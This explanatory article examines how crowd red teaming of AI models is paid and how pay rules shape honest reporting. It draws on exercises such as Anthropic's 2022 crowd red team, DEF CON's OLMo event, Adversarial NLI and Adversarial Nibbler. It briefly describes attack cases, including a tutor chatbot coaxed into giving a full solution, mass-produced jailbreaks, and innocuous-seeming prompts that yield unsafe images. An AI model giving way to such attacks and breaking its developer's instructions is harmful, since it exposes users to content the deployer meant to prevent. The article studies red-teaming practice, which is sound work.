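# Paying crowd red teamers for honest reports

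## How crowd red teaming is paid and how reports go wrong

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, plan or organisation to find its weaknesses. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and computer security specialists later adopted it. In AI, red teaming usually has a narrower meaning: people, or sometimes other programs, converse with an AI system and try to make it do something its developer does not want, such as insult the user, leak private data or help with a crime. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, identifies three kinds of red team: hand-picked experts, crowds, and language models.

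Crowd red teaming gives the job to many outside people at once. Some organisers hire workers on crowdwork platforms, where people do short paid tasks online. Others invite the public to an event. In late 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an open exercise with the US standards institute NIST in which, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), participants tried to get as many violations as possible out of three language models. Organisers use crowds for breadth, because a general-purpose model accepts almost any input, no in-house team can think of everything, and experts are expensive. But they worry about the quality of the work, and one practitioner quoted in Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) complained that "people just want to hurry up and get paid".

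A school might use a chatbot as a maths tutor and instruct it to give hints but never the full solution. (OpenAI has used a case like this to illustrate how its models should behave.) A red teamer, a person whom the organiser pays to make the system misbehave and report it, plays a pupil who has to find the sides of a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. The red teamer gets the tutor to give the answer, 5 by 8 metres, and then sends in a submission, which consists of the transcript and a sentence claiming that the tutor broke its instructions. A validator, which may be a person or a program, compares the submission with the success criterion, the rule that sets which behaviour earns money. Here the criterion might be that the tutor states the full solution before the pupil has found it.

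### Paying for time and paying for results

An organiser can pay by the hour or by the task, whether or not the system misbehaves, or per success, for each submission that a validator accepts. Payment per success can be a bonus on top of a wage or a bounty, which is a posted price for each accepted finding. A prize goes only to the winners of a competition, so most entrants earn nothing. Some competitions also tie the score to the length of the conversation and give no points beyond a set number of turns, so entrants gain nothing by finding failures that take longer to produce.

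*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest view of actual practice, reviewing 228 exercises and methods. Only 38 of these used human red teamers; the other 190 were automated. The review lists 12 of the 38 as offering monetary incentives and two as offering non-monetary ones, which leaves 24 on neither list. Some of those 24 may still have paid their red teamers, because the review drew only on public documents and organisers differ widely in what they disclose.

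Feffer and colleagues also do not count how many of the twelve paid by the hour, by the task or by result, so their review does not show how common each form is. They do report amounts, from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for experts, and note that some organisers added rewards for performance. Of the five exercises they describe most fully, only one, a competition involving the UK AI Security Institute, offered prize money. Among the other four, Anthropic and Meta paid crowd workers, the South Korean university KAIST paid the $38, and the security company Gray Swan paid professionals the $2,000 for ten hours of work. Fixed pay therefore looks common, but the evidence is weak because there are only five exercises and the reviewers picked them for their variety.

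A well-known weakness of paying for time is that it rewards low effort. Economists use "effort" to mean the time and attention that a person puts into a task and that the payer cannot observe directly. If a session pays $38, a red teamer who invents careful tests, at an effort cost of $10, comes out $28 ahead. One who types whatever comes to mind, at an effort cost of $2, comes out $36 ahead. On money alone, idling is therefore the dominant strategy under fixed pay, meaning that it is a person's best choice whatever the other participants do.

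Red teamers have motives other than money. Organisers appeal to their wish to make AI safer, and a worker may hope for another job. Milder versions of the problem still occur. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues noted that some red teamers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that were harder to produce might go untested.

### Three claims in one submission

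Paying per success removes the reward for idling and makes pay depend entirely on the submission. A participant who submits a report claims that the output occurred, that it meets the success criterion, and that it is new. People can abuse each of these claims, and all three caused trouble at an exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days they filed 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 pool. To earn a bounty, a participant had to convince a panel that the model's behaviour contradicted its documentation.

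Red teamers abuse the claim that the output occurred through fabrication, which means reporting something that did not happen or does not work as described. In the tutor example, a red teamer could edit the transcript or cut the message in which the "pupil" already gave the answer. Logging stops the crude versions. The software at DEF CON recorded every prompt and output, so an invented transcript would have matched nothing in the log. Even so, when the panel spot-checked the data behind the reports, it found several whose arguments did not fit their data. Some of these mismatches may have been due to carelessness. Language models also vary in their answers to the same prompt, so a validator's failure to reproduce an output does not prove that the red teamer fabricated it.

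Borderline submissions are harder to police because nothing in them is false. The output is real, but it may not meet the criterion. For example, the tutor might write out the equation for the garden, factorise it, and leave the pupil to read off the width, which could count as either a hint or a solution. The DEF CON panel had harder cases, where whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it or where the user lived. Some depictions of religious figures, for instance, are illegal in one country and welcome in another. Singh and colleagues borrow two terms from the 2024 survey to describe this difference. People agree on how to define a "consentive" risk, such as a leak of private information, but disagree on how to define a "dissentive" one, such as unfairness. Borderline submissions are probably most common for dissentive risks.

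A tighter criterion would help, but an organiser who wants unexpected findings has to accept some doubtful cases. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red teamers given a list of known harms tend to rely on it, even when the organiser encourages them to look beyond it. Another objected that a fixed definition overrides the worker's own judgement of what is harmful, and that judgement is one reason for hiring a varied crowd.

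Red teamers may submit copies or trivial variants of earlier reports and claim they are new. For example, changing a garden to a swimming pool in a known prompt produces a new transcript but no new finding. To catch this, validators have to know what everyone else has submitted. Red teamers usually don't know this either, so many duplicates are innocent. The organiser also has to decide whether "new" means a new prompt, a new method or a new flaw, which are very different things to pay for.

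At DEF CON, the panel wanted evidence that the model failed systematically, but participants from the security world kept sending single prompts that had worked once. On the first day, the panel introduced two bounties, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. McGregor and colleagues write that the $50 bounty "opened the floodgates" to mass-producible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards by concealing the user's intent. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for these jailbreaks.

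Yet the organisers do not regret offering the $50 bounty for single prompts. One security engineer who began with single prompts went on to win two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus, and the organisers believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. He earned $2,350 in all, which leaves $350, or seven small bounties. They advise keeping some reward for single prompts but limiting it. They also suggest publishing successful reports, which would leave the panel with much less explaining to do and far fewer duplicates to weed out, and would presumably show everyone what to imitate.

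### What red teamers leave out

Red teamers may withhold findings from the organiser in the hope of a better reward, such as a higher bounty, a coming competition or another buyer. Suppose two red teamers have independently found the same flaw, and only the first report of it earns anything. A quick report earns $50, while a full report earns $500 but takes another day. If both wait to submit a full report, each has an even chance of finishing first, which is worth $250 on average. If only one waits, that one gets nothing. If both report immediately, each has an even chance of the $50.

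So each red teamer does best to wait if the other waits, and to report if the other reports. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither person would gain by changing their choice alone. Neither waiting nor reporting is a dominant strategy, and which equilibrium occurs depends on what each red teamer expects the other to do. Waiting need not be bad for the organiser, who set the $500 bounty to get fuller reports, but it delays work on fixing the flaw by another day.

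Red teamers also withhold reports for reasons other than money. Contract red teamers told Singh and colleagues that they often chose not to raise a safety issue with the company that had hired them. They had signed confidentiality agreements and feared that if they raised the issue, discussing it publicly later would be a breach.

The other omission, probably far more common, is that red teamers don't report failed attempts, because nobody pays for them. Without the failures, the organiser can't compute the attack success rate, the usual summary of such an exercise, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a crowd makes 200 attempts on the maths tutor and 10 succeed, a rate of 5%. The red teamers report all 10 successes, because those earn money, but only 30 of the 190 failures. The organiser sees 10 successes in 40 attempts and concludes that the rate is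 25%.

If the true success rate is *p* and a share *s* of the unsuccessful attempts reaches the organiser, the apparent rate is *p* / (*p* + *s*(1 − *p*)). When *s* is zero, every system that has ever failed appears to fail 100% of the time. Missing attempts can also make the less safe of two systems look safer. Suppose a second tutor has a complete log showing 10 successes in 50 attempts, or 20%. It looks slightly safer than the first tutor, whose apparent rate is 25%, but it actually fails four times as often.

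McGregor and colleagues point out that the full log at DEF CON dealt with much of this, because participants could not mislead the panel by showing only the cases in which the model went wrong. But a log does not show whether a red teamer rehearsed on another copy of the model, and someone still has to decide whether an attempt is one message, one conversation or one afternoon of trying. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack method works better, rest on success rates that do not support the comparison.

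The wording of the instructions also seems to affect the attack success rate. After their review, Feffer and colleagues ran an experiment in which a language model made a total of 22,500 attacks on five open models, with only the instructions varied. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they explicitly defined it. The cause is uncertain because the instructions came from five source texts that differed in several respects. The experiment also gives no evidence about the effect of pay, since language models aren't paid.

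### When a weak submission is worth sending

Most of the abuses occur because a submission can be profitable even when it is unlikely to be accepted. Suppose a submission costs *c* to write, counting the red teamer's time as money, and earns *B* if a validator accepts it, which happens with probability *a*. The red teamer then receives *aB* on average, so submitting pays whenever *aB* exceeds *c*. With a bounty of $50 and a cost of $1, any submission with more than a 2% chance of acceptance is worth sending. That can include a doubtful case or a reworded copy, so the red teamer can profit without believing in the submission or lying in it.

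The same arithmetic shows how low-effort submissions compete with good ones. Suppose a careful report takes $200 worth of work and has a 60% chance of earning $500. Its average gain is $300 minus $200, or $100. For the same $200 of work, a red teamer could write 200 submissions that take $1 of work each and have a 3% chance of earning $50. On average six of them succeed, and the gain is again $100. The red teamer has no financial reason to prefer either approach, but the second gives validators 200 submissions to read instead of one, which takes more than 33 hours at ten minutes each.

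For a worthless submission, *a* is the rate at which validators wrongly accept such submissions. If they accept one in ten, each worthless submission earns its sender $5 on average and costs $1. To remove the profit at these prices, validators would have to accept no more than one in fifty, which is hard when the criterion is vague.

The harm from such mistakes depends on the base rate, the share of submissions that truly meet the success criterion. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions (5%) are genuine, and validators judge both genuine and bad submissions correctly 90% of the time. They accept 45 genuine submissions and 95 bad ones, so about two thirds of the bounties go to submissions that did not deserve them. An influx of low-effort submissions lowers the base rate, so a smaller share of the same validators' acceptances is correct.

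An organiser can cut the bounty, demand more evidence so that *c* rises, or sharpen the criterion so that *a* falls for bad submissions. When the DEF CON panel began to require proof of a general failure for jailbreaks, it mainly raised *c*. An organiser usually cannot charge the red teamer money. Economists call this constraint limited liability, meaning that a worker can earn nothing but cannot end up owing money. A hopeless submission therefore costs its sender at most the dollar it took to write, unless rejected reports carry some other penalty, such as a worse reputation score on the platform.

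## Fixed pay and self-rated success: Anthropic's 2022 crowd red team

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to try to make its chatbots misbehave. This is still the best-documented case of crowd red teaming in which pay did not depend on success. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the method in detail, and Anthropic published the dataset of 38,961 attacks.

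Of the 324 red teamers, 307 came from the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The other 17 came from the freelance marketplace Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Before each conversation, red teamers wrote a short description of the planned attack. After each message, the interface showed two possible replies, and they picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, they rated the attack from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so red teamers judged the success of their own attacks by their own criteria.

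Ganguli and colleagues mention neither a bonus for success nor any screening for quality. A companion paper about the same data collection, Bai, Jones and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), does mention bonuses, but for Mechanical Turk workers who lost paid time to technical problems. Anthropic screened workers lightly. It invited those with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, spot-checked their writing and banned a small number for very poor work. It also picked out about 30 preferred workers, who regularly received the high-priority tasks. Anthropic gave the red-teaming tasks largely to the remaining Mechanical Turk workers, whom it had vetted less.

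### Why pay per task rewards volume

At the lower rate, red teamers on Mechanical Turk earned $1.50 per conversation, whatever happened in it. A red teamer who spent six minutes on each conversation made $15 an hour, and one who spent two minutes made $45.

Some red teamers reused a fill-in-the-blank sentence, changing a couple of words each time. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to complete as many tasks as possible. These attacks are real attempts and may succeed, but the fiftieth version of a template adds little to the first. According to the dataset's documentation, many of these attacks are redundant.

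Fixed pay also covered attempts that hardly tested anything. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited a closely related Anthropic dataset and found red-teaming prompts ranging from a question about alphabet soup to requests about violent crime. They attribute this range to the lack of a definition of harm, though the pay rule probably contributed.

About 50 of the 324 red teamers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. They averaged more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. High output doesn't prove that the work was bad, and Ganguli and colleagues found that their main comparisons between models still held after they adjusted for differences between red teamers. But an organiser who hires a large crowd to get a wide range of ideas may not want most of them to come from 50 people.

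Hourly pay gives workers no reward for rushing, but it still rewards idling. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, and write that pay on Mechanical Turk "incentivized quicker conversations". About half of the preferred workers came from each platform, but those on Mechanical Turk usually produced 80–85% of a week's data. They also chose to take on more work, so the gap does not measure the effect of pay alone.

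### How far reviewers agreed on success

To find out whether other people would call the same attacks successful, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts, 500 from each of two models. Three Upwork reviewers, paid at least $20 an hour, rated the attack in each transcript on the same scale from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues summarised the results with Fleiss's kappa, which measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance.

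The correction for chance matters because people can agree often without reading anything. Suppose two reviewers each mark a random 35% of transcripts as successes. Both say yes to 12.25% of the transcripts (0.35 × 0.35) and both say no to 42.25% (0.65 × 0.65), so they agree on 54.5%. If *P* is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and *E* is the share expected by chance, then

kappa = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

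Reviewers who agreed on 77% of these transcripts would score (0.77 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.49. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means that raters agree less often than chance would predict. (Ganguli and colleagues equate "no agreement" with minus infinity, which is a slip, but it doesn't affect their figures.)

Agreement among the red teamer and the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32 on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as success. Part of that rise comes from the statistic itself, because Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 0 and 4. Among the three reviewers alone, the yes-or-no kappa was 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair agreement on what constitutes a successful attack".

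Nobody's pay depended on these judgements, but in a scheme that pays per success they would determine who gets paid. If each reviewer accepts a share *q* of submissions, a second reviewer will accept a submission that the first accepted with probability *q* + kappa × (1 − *q*). With *q* at 35%, the rate at which Anthropic's red teamers called their own attacks successful, and kappa at 0.55, that probability is 71%, so a second reviewer would have refused to pay for 29% of the submissions that the first accepted.

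The same figures imply that a second reviewer would accept about 16% of the submissions that the first rejected. With a $50 bounty, sending a rejected submission to a new reviewer is therefore worth about $8 on average. A red teamer who values the time needed to reword it at less than $8 has a reason to try again, whether or not the first reviewer was right.

Organisers can ask several reviewers to judge each submission, or use statistical models that correct for unreliable raters. Neither helps much if all the reviewers lack the necessary knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues doubted, for example, that crowd workers could tell whether a model's answer to a dangerous chemistry question would work.

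Paying red teamers more when others agree with them would create a different problem by steering them towards easy topics. When Bai and colleagues had workers review one another's conversations, those who often took on difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between two replies was harder.

### More recent evidence on agreement

Some later exercises have reached much higher agreement. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 17 trained annotators rate 2,904 replies from four models on a five-point scale with a written description of each point. Agreement was about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. The training and the descriptions may have helped, but the models also differed greatly in how often they produced harmful replies, which probably made many replies easy to rate.

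In their follow-up, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) report an alpha of 0.94 for OpenAI's GPT-4o but only 0.28 for its successor GPT-5, even though raters gave GPT-5's replies the same score 62% of the time. A statistic designed for lopsided ratings came to 0.93 for GPT-5. Ford and colleagues suggest that some models' replies are inherently more ambiguous. Another likely reason is that when nearly all replies get low scores, raters would often agree by chance, so a few disagreements lower alpha or kappa sharply.

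The low figures are more than an artefact, at least where money is involved. If two reviewers each accept 5% of submissions and agree on 95% of them, they agree mainly about failures, which earn no payment. Kappa is only 0.47, and the second reviewer would reject half of what the first accepted.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* contains a real case of this kind. In that 2026 study, two people judged the same 1,050 prompt-reply pairs and agreed on 92.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.66, but one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other only 103. These figures imply that 68 of the 78 disagreements were pairs that only the first annotator marked as harmful. At $50 per success, red teamers would have earned $8,050 under the first annotator's judgments and $5,150 under the second's. Averaging over many reviewers would smooth out such differences in strictness,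 but when a red teamer's work goes to one reviewer, the pay depends on which reviewer it is.

Automated validators disagree similarly. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight of them to the same 1,040 replies from two models. All eight agreed in rejecting 918 replies and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had labelled as successes. Some validators counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, while others required content that could plausibly cause harm. The human labels came from one person and may be wrong in places.

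The cutoff for success can matter as much as the judgement itself. In Wan and colleagues' study, one evaluator's scores gave a success rate of 4.6% when 3 or more out of 5 counted as success, but 1.3% when only the top score did. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study of attacks in several languages and places, agreement on an Indian sample was 0.65 because one reviewer was very cautious. Lowering the cutoff from 4 to 3 raised agreement to 0.985. An organiser who pays per success should therefore fix the cutoff before anyone starts work, so that it can't be changed afterwards to raise or cut pay.

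Written rules help less than one might hope. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, annotators received the specific rule that a reply might have broken. Individual annotators matched the dataset's label, which a language model had produced, only 72.6% of the time, and the majority of ten annotators matched it 82.7% of the time. Long training seems to help more, though a crowd that gathers for a weekend will not get as much practice. For *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier safety dataset, researchers discussed difficult cases with their annotation company almost daily, and agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months.

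### Were the self-ratings honest?

Anthropic's red teamers earned the same for failed conversations as for successful ones, so they had no direct financial reason to exaggerate, and many readily admitted failure. They reported success in only about 35% of attacks, and their ratings of their own success clustered at 0 and 4, with more at 0. Equal pay also meant that the organisers received the failures that red teamers tend to leave out when only successes earn money.

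Ganguli and colleagues also compared the self-ratings with harmlessness scores from a preference model, a program they trained to predict which of two replies people would consider less harmful. They scored each reply and used the lowest score in each conversation. Attacks that red teamers rated as more successful tended to have lower scores, meaning more harmful replies, but the scores varied widely among attacks with the same self-rating.

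The two measures also led to different conclusions about the models. Self-ratings showed no clear trend with model size, but harmlessness scores suggested that larger models were harder to attack if Anthropic had trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies people prefer. Those models' good scores were partly to be expected, because Anthropic had trained them to score well on the preference model.

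The preference model isn't an independent check on the red teamers either. It was trained on their choices between pairs of replies, so it may miss the same kinds of harm they did. Its scores also measured something slightly different from the red teamers' ratings of their own success. A red teamer who set out to get a mild insult and got one could fairly report complete success, while the preference model might score the reply as only slightly harmful.

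The reviewers' ratings are a better check, and they suggest that red teamers may have judged their own work differently. Four raters form six pairs, three of which include the red teamer. If agreement averaged 0.55 across the reviewers' own pairs and 0.49 across all six, it averaged roughly 0.43 across the pairs with the red teamer. This does not show that red teamers inflated their ratings, because knowing what they had been trying to do could have made them either stricter or more generous than a stranger. Ganguli and colleagues do not report whether self-ratings were higher or lower on average than the reviewers', and their list of the fields in the published dataset includes the self-ratings but not the reviewers' ratings of success.

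Anthropic did not pay any group according to its self-ratings, so even a close match with reviewers' judgments would not show how fixed pay affected the self-ratings. Because pay didn't depend on the ratings, red teamers also had little reason to think carefully about them, and a careless rating can look much like an honest disagreement. Some may have believed that reporting success would bring more work. A better test would randomly assign some red teamers to earn a bonus for each success they reported, then have reviewers judge everyone's transcripts without knowing who was in which group. If the bonus group claimed more successes but the reviewers found no more, the difference in claims would measure how much the bonus increased exaggeration.

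## Bonuses that other workers must confirm: Adversarial NLI and Adversarial Nibbler

Organisers can pay for success without rewarding exaggeration by making the bonus depend on other people's agreement. Adversarial NLI, a dataset from 2019, paid crowd workers extra for fooling a language model only if other workers confirmed the error. Adversarial Nibbler, a competition that began in 2023, gave red teamers points in proportion to the number of validators who agreed with them.

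The models that participants fooled in both projects are long obsolete. No well-known exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to use either project's bonus rule in its original form, though organisers disclose so little about pay that some may. OpenAI's exercise for *IH-Challenge* (2026) instead set a bounty, usually $510, for each group of people attacking the same target. The older projects are still useful because their organisers published how often validators rejected a claimed success.

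### How Adversarial NLI paid and checked its writers

NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave workers on Mechanical Turk a short passage and a target label of "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or "neither". The worker had to write a statement that fit the target label but that a model would label differently. One passage reported that a biker had collided with a lamppost. Given the target "definitely correct", a worker wrote that the lamppost was stationary. The model chose "neither", so the worker had apparently succeeded.

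Workers saw the model's answer immediately and kept writing until the model made an error or they ran out of tries. They had five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. After an error, they explained why they thought the model had gone wrong. They earned a standard rate, which rose as the rounds became harder, plus a bonus for each error that other workers confirmed. Nie and colleagues do not give the amounts.

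Two validators checked each claimed error by labeling the example themselves. If both agreed with the writer, the error counted. If they disagreed with each other, a third validator broke the tie. Two validators who agreed on a different label overruled the writer, and if no validators agreed, the researchers discarded the example.

Each round used a stronger model than the last. The table shows how often the model's label differed from the writer's, how often validators confirmed that the model was wrong, and what share of the claimed errors they did not confirm.

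| Round | Errors before verification | Errors after verification | Share of claimed errors that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 51% |
| All | 18.54% | 9.52% | 49% |

### Why half of the claimed errors failed

Some workers may have cheated by writing a merely plausible claim when their target was "definitely correct", so that a model that rightly answered "neither" appeared to be wrong. The bonus gave them little reason to do this, because validators would probably reject the claim. But an apparent error also ended the task, which could save the worker up to nine more tries, and the standard rate apparently didn't depend on verification.

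However, honest mistakes could explain the whole gap. Suppose writers accidentally mislabel 10 of every 100 statements, and the model labels 90% of all statements correctly. The model gets 9 of the 90 correctly labelled statements wrong, and these are genuine successes for the writers. It gets 9 of the 10 mislabelled statements right, but these look like errors because the model disagrees with the writer. Half of the 18 claimed errors would then fail confirmation, which is very close to what happened in rounds 2 and 3.

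Mislabelling 10% of statements would not be unusual. In SNLI and MNLI, two earlier datasets whose writers were not trying to fool a model, validators agreed with the writer's label only about 85% of the time. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) directly compared workers who tried to fool a model with workers who simply wrote statements. Validators checked both groups' statements, and the researchers discarded the adversarial ones only slightly more often, so trying to fool a model does not seem to have made workers much less careful or honest.

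The rise in the share of failed claims from 38% to 51% also doesn't show that workers became less honest. Out of every 100 attempts, failed claims fell from about 11 in the first round to 9 in the later ones, while confirmed model errors fell from 18 to between 8 and 9. As a model improves, fewer attempts succeed, so the same rate of mistaken claims makes up a larger share of all claims. An organiser who tested a safer chatbot with an equally careful crowd would see the same effect.

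Other claims were ambiguous. In one passage, a man called Greg answers a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. A worker aiming for "definitely incorrect" wrote that he gave some of it. The model labeled this "definitely correct", which is defensible, since anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it. Both validators agreed with the worker, so the claim counted as a success. Such cases seem to have been rare among confirmed errors, since an expert who reviewed 500 from each round flagged only 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable. Nie and colleagues report no similar review of the rejected claims, where ambiguity was probably more common.

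### What later Dynabench projects changed

In 2020, several of the same researchers launched Dynabench, an online platform where people try to fool models and other people check the results. Checking adds to the cost. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Dynabench* that writing and validating an Adversarial NLI example costs about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI. For hate speech, which is harder to judge, they hired and trained analysts instead of paying a crowd.

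Projects on the platform tried different bonus rules. *DynaSent* (2020), which collected sentences whose tone a model misjudged, paid $0.30 for a task of up to ten attempts and another $0.30 for each success that validators confirmed. It also temporarily barred workers who consistently failed to produce confirmed successes. The threat of losing future work can replace a fine, but honest workers can also be barred when the model is hard to fool.

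*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) dropped the requirement that other workers confirm each success. Workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage and $0.15 more for each question that the model got wrong. A program judged the model's answer by comparing it with the worker's own, so a worker who marked a wrong answer could earn the bonus because the model was right. Other workers checked about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a worker's examples if at least 20% of the checked ones were wrong.

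The bonus also seems to have changed what people asked. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned workers either to fool a model or to write ordinary questions. In samples of equal size, 50 of the questions that fooled one of the models began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary questions. The researchers suspect that workers noticed the model was good at dates and avoided asking about them. A few workers, against instructions, wrote puzzles about the passage itself, such as asking for a number one digit less than the largest number in it. Validators can reject puzzles that break the rules, but confirming successes one at a time doesn't keep the collection varied.

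*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) again paid only for confirmed successes, with three validators per question. By then the model was so hard to fool that only 1.86% of questions succeeded, compared with 0.63% when workers had no model to beat. At that rate, even a $1 bonus would add less than two cents to the average pay for a question. Workers didn't have to fool the model to finish, and those trying to fool it spent a median of 61.5 seconds on a question, only about four seconds longer than those with no model to beat. A small bonus for confirmed successes probably leads to little extra effort when success is this rare.

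None of these projects paid for success alone. Even *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), which offered a fairly large bonus of $1.00 for fooling the model, paid $2.00 for every question. Base pay protects workers who try hard and fail, which reduces the temptation to invent a success.

*longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) describes a contest on Dynabench that limited the number of claims instead. Each team submitted 100 official questions, and the team with the highest rate of confirmed errors won. This penalises bad submissions without charging anyone money, because a weak question takes a place that a better one could have filled. It would also discourage red teamers from submitting unusual findings that validators might not recognise.

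### How Adversarial Nibbler scored submissions

Adversarial Nibbler also ran on Dynabench, but its participants attacked text-to-image models. They looked for prompts that seem safe but produce unsafe images, such as a request for a horse asleep in ketchup that yields what looks like a dead horse in blood. In the first round, 88 people submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs between July and October 2023 (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Nibbler*). The organisers offered a place on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop, but no money.

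Five validators judged each submission. The participant gained 0.2 points, up to 1 point in total, for every validator who rated the prompt safe and the image unsafe. The validators came from a pool of 14 professional raters, whom the organisers tested on examples with known answers. Dynabench projects often have participants check one another's work, but Quaye and colleagues considered it unethical to require this with disturbing images.

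The organizers chose proportional points because they expected validators to disagree about safety. A submission that convinced only some validators would still earn credit, and the clearest cases would earn the most. Earlier plans had been less specific. *DataPerf* (2022) proposed a score for the number and severity of successful attacks, and a design paper also called *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023) proposed a weighted score across the five raters.

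The organisers then multiplied each participant's total by a creativity score. Having few near-duplicate prompts added 0.5 to this multiplier. Prompts that differed widely in meaning could add up to 0.2, and a variety of attack methods, harms and targeted groups could add up to 0.15. If the multiplier started at 1, as seems likely, the most varied entrant could raise their total by 85%. Participants labelled their own methods and harms, so some of the variety could have come from choosing different labels for similar prompts. It is unknown whether the multiplier made anyone more inventive, since testing this would take an experiment with a comparison group.

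Participants could still earn more points by submitting more, because points added up and rejected submissions carried no penalty. One participant tried about 7,161 prompts and submitted 566 pairs, 37% of the total. Quaye and colleagues had to use a sample of this person's work to keep it from dominating their analysis.

Submissions that met one half of the success criterion were also less likely to meet the other. Figures from Quaye and colleagues imply that prompts most validators considered safe led to unsafe images 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the other prompts. Validators often recognized a disguise, such as ketchup for blood, and rated the prompt itself unsafe. Only about 31% of submissions meet both halves when each is decided by majority vote.

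### Proportional points and majority rules compared

Under a majority rule, a submission would earn a full point if at least three of the five validators confirmed it and nothing otherwise. If each validator independently confirms it with probability *p*, the expected score is *p* under proportional points. Under the majority rule it is the probability of three, four or five confirmations:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

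Adversarial NLI's check works like a majority of three, for which the corresponding formula is *p*²(3 − 2*p*).

| Chance that each validator confirms | Proportional points | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Majority rules therefore discourage weak submissions. Suppose a point is worth $50 and a submission takes $5 of work. If each validator has a 20% chance of confirming the submission, it earns $10 on average under proportional points, which is a profit. Under a majority rule with five validators, it earns about $2.90, which is a loss. A worker would need about 17 such submissions to expect one full point under the majority rule, compared with five under proportional points. At these prices, a submission is profitable if each validator's chance of confirming it is above 10% under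 proportional points, or above about 25% under the majority rule.

The rules also reward stronger evidence differently. If extra evidence raises each validator's chance of confirming a submission from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected payment rises by $10 under proportional points and by about $18 under the majority rule. Raising that chance from 0.9 to 1 adds $5 under proportional points but only 43 cents under the majority rule, so the majority rule gives a red teamer with a fairly convincing report almost no reason to make it clearer.

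Majority payments depend more on luck in borderline cases. If two separate panels of five judged the same submission with a *p* of 0.4, they would disagree 43% of the time about whether the red teamer should earn $50 or nothing. All these figures assume that validators vote independently. Validators who share the same training and blind spots tend to vote alike, which shrinks the difference between the rules. If all five always voted alike, both rules would produce the same payments.

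An intermediate option is to pay in steps. *WinoGAViL* (2022) used a game in which workers wrote word clues that people could solve but an AI model could not. It paid a bonus of $0.03 for a score of 50 to 60, rising to $0.27 for a score of 80 or more. Stepped bonuses like these give partial credit, but a strong submission still earns several times more than a weak one.

A low confirmation rate can mean that a submission is poor, or that it shows a harm that only some people recognise. A majority rule treats both as failures. In Adversarial Nibbler, participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 images. At least one of the five validators saw this in 150 images, at least two saw it in 22, and three or more saw it in only 3. Validators agreed with participants far more often about sexual content, which participants reported in 821 images and a majority of validators saw in 769. Quaye and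 colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they consider a stereotype.

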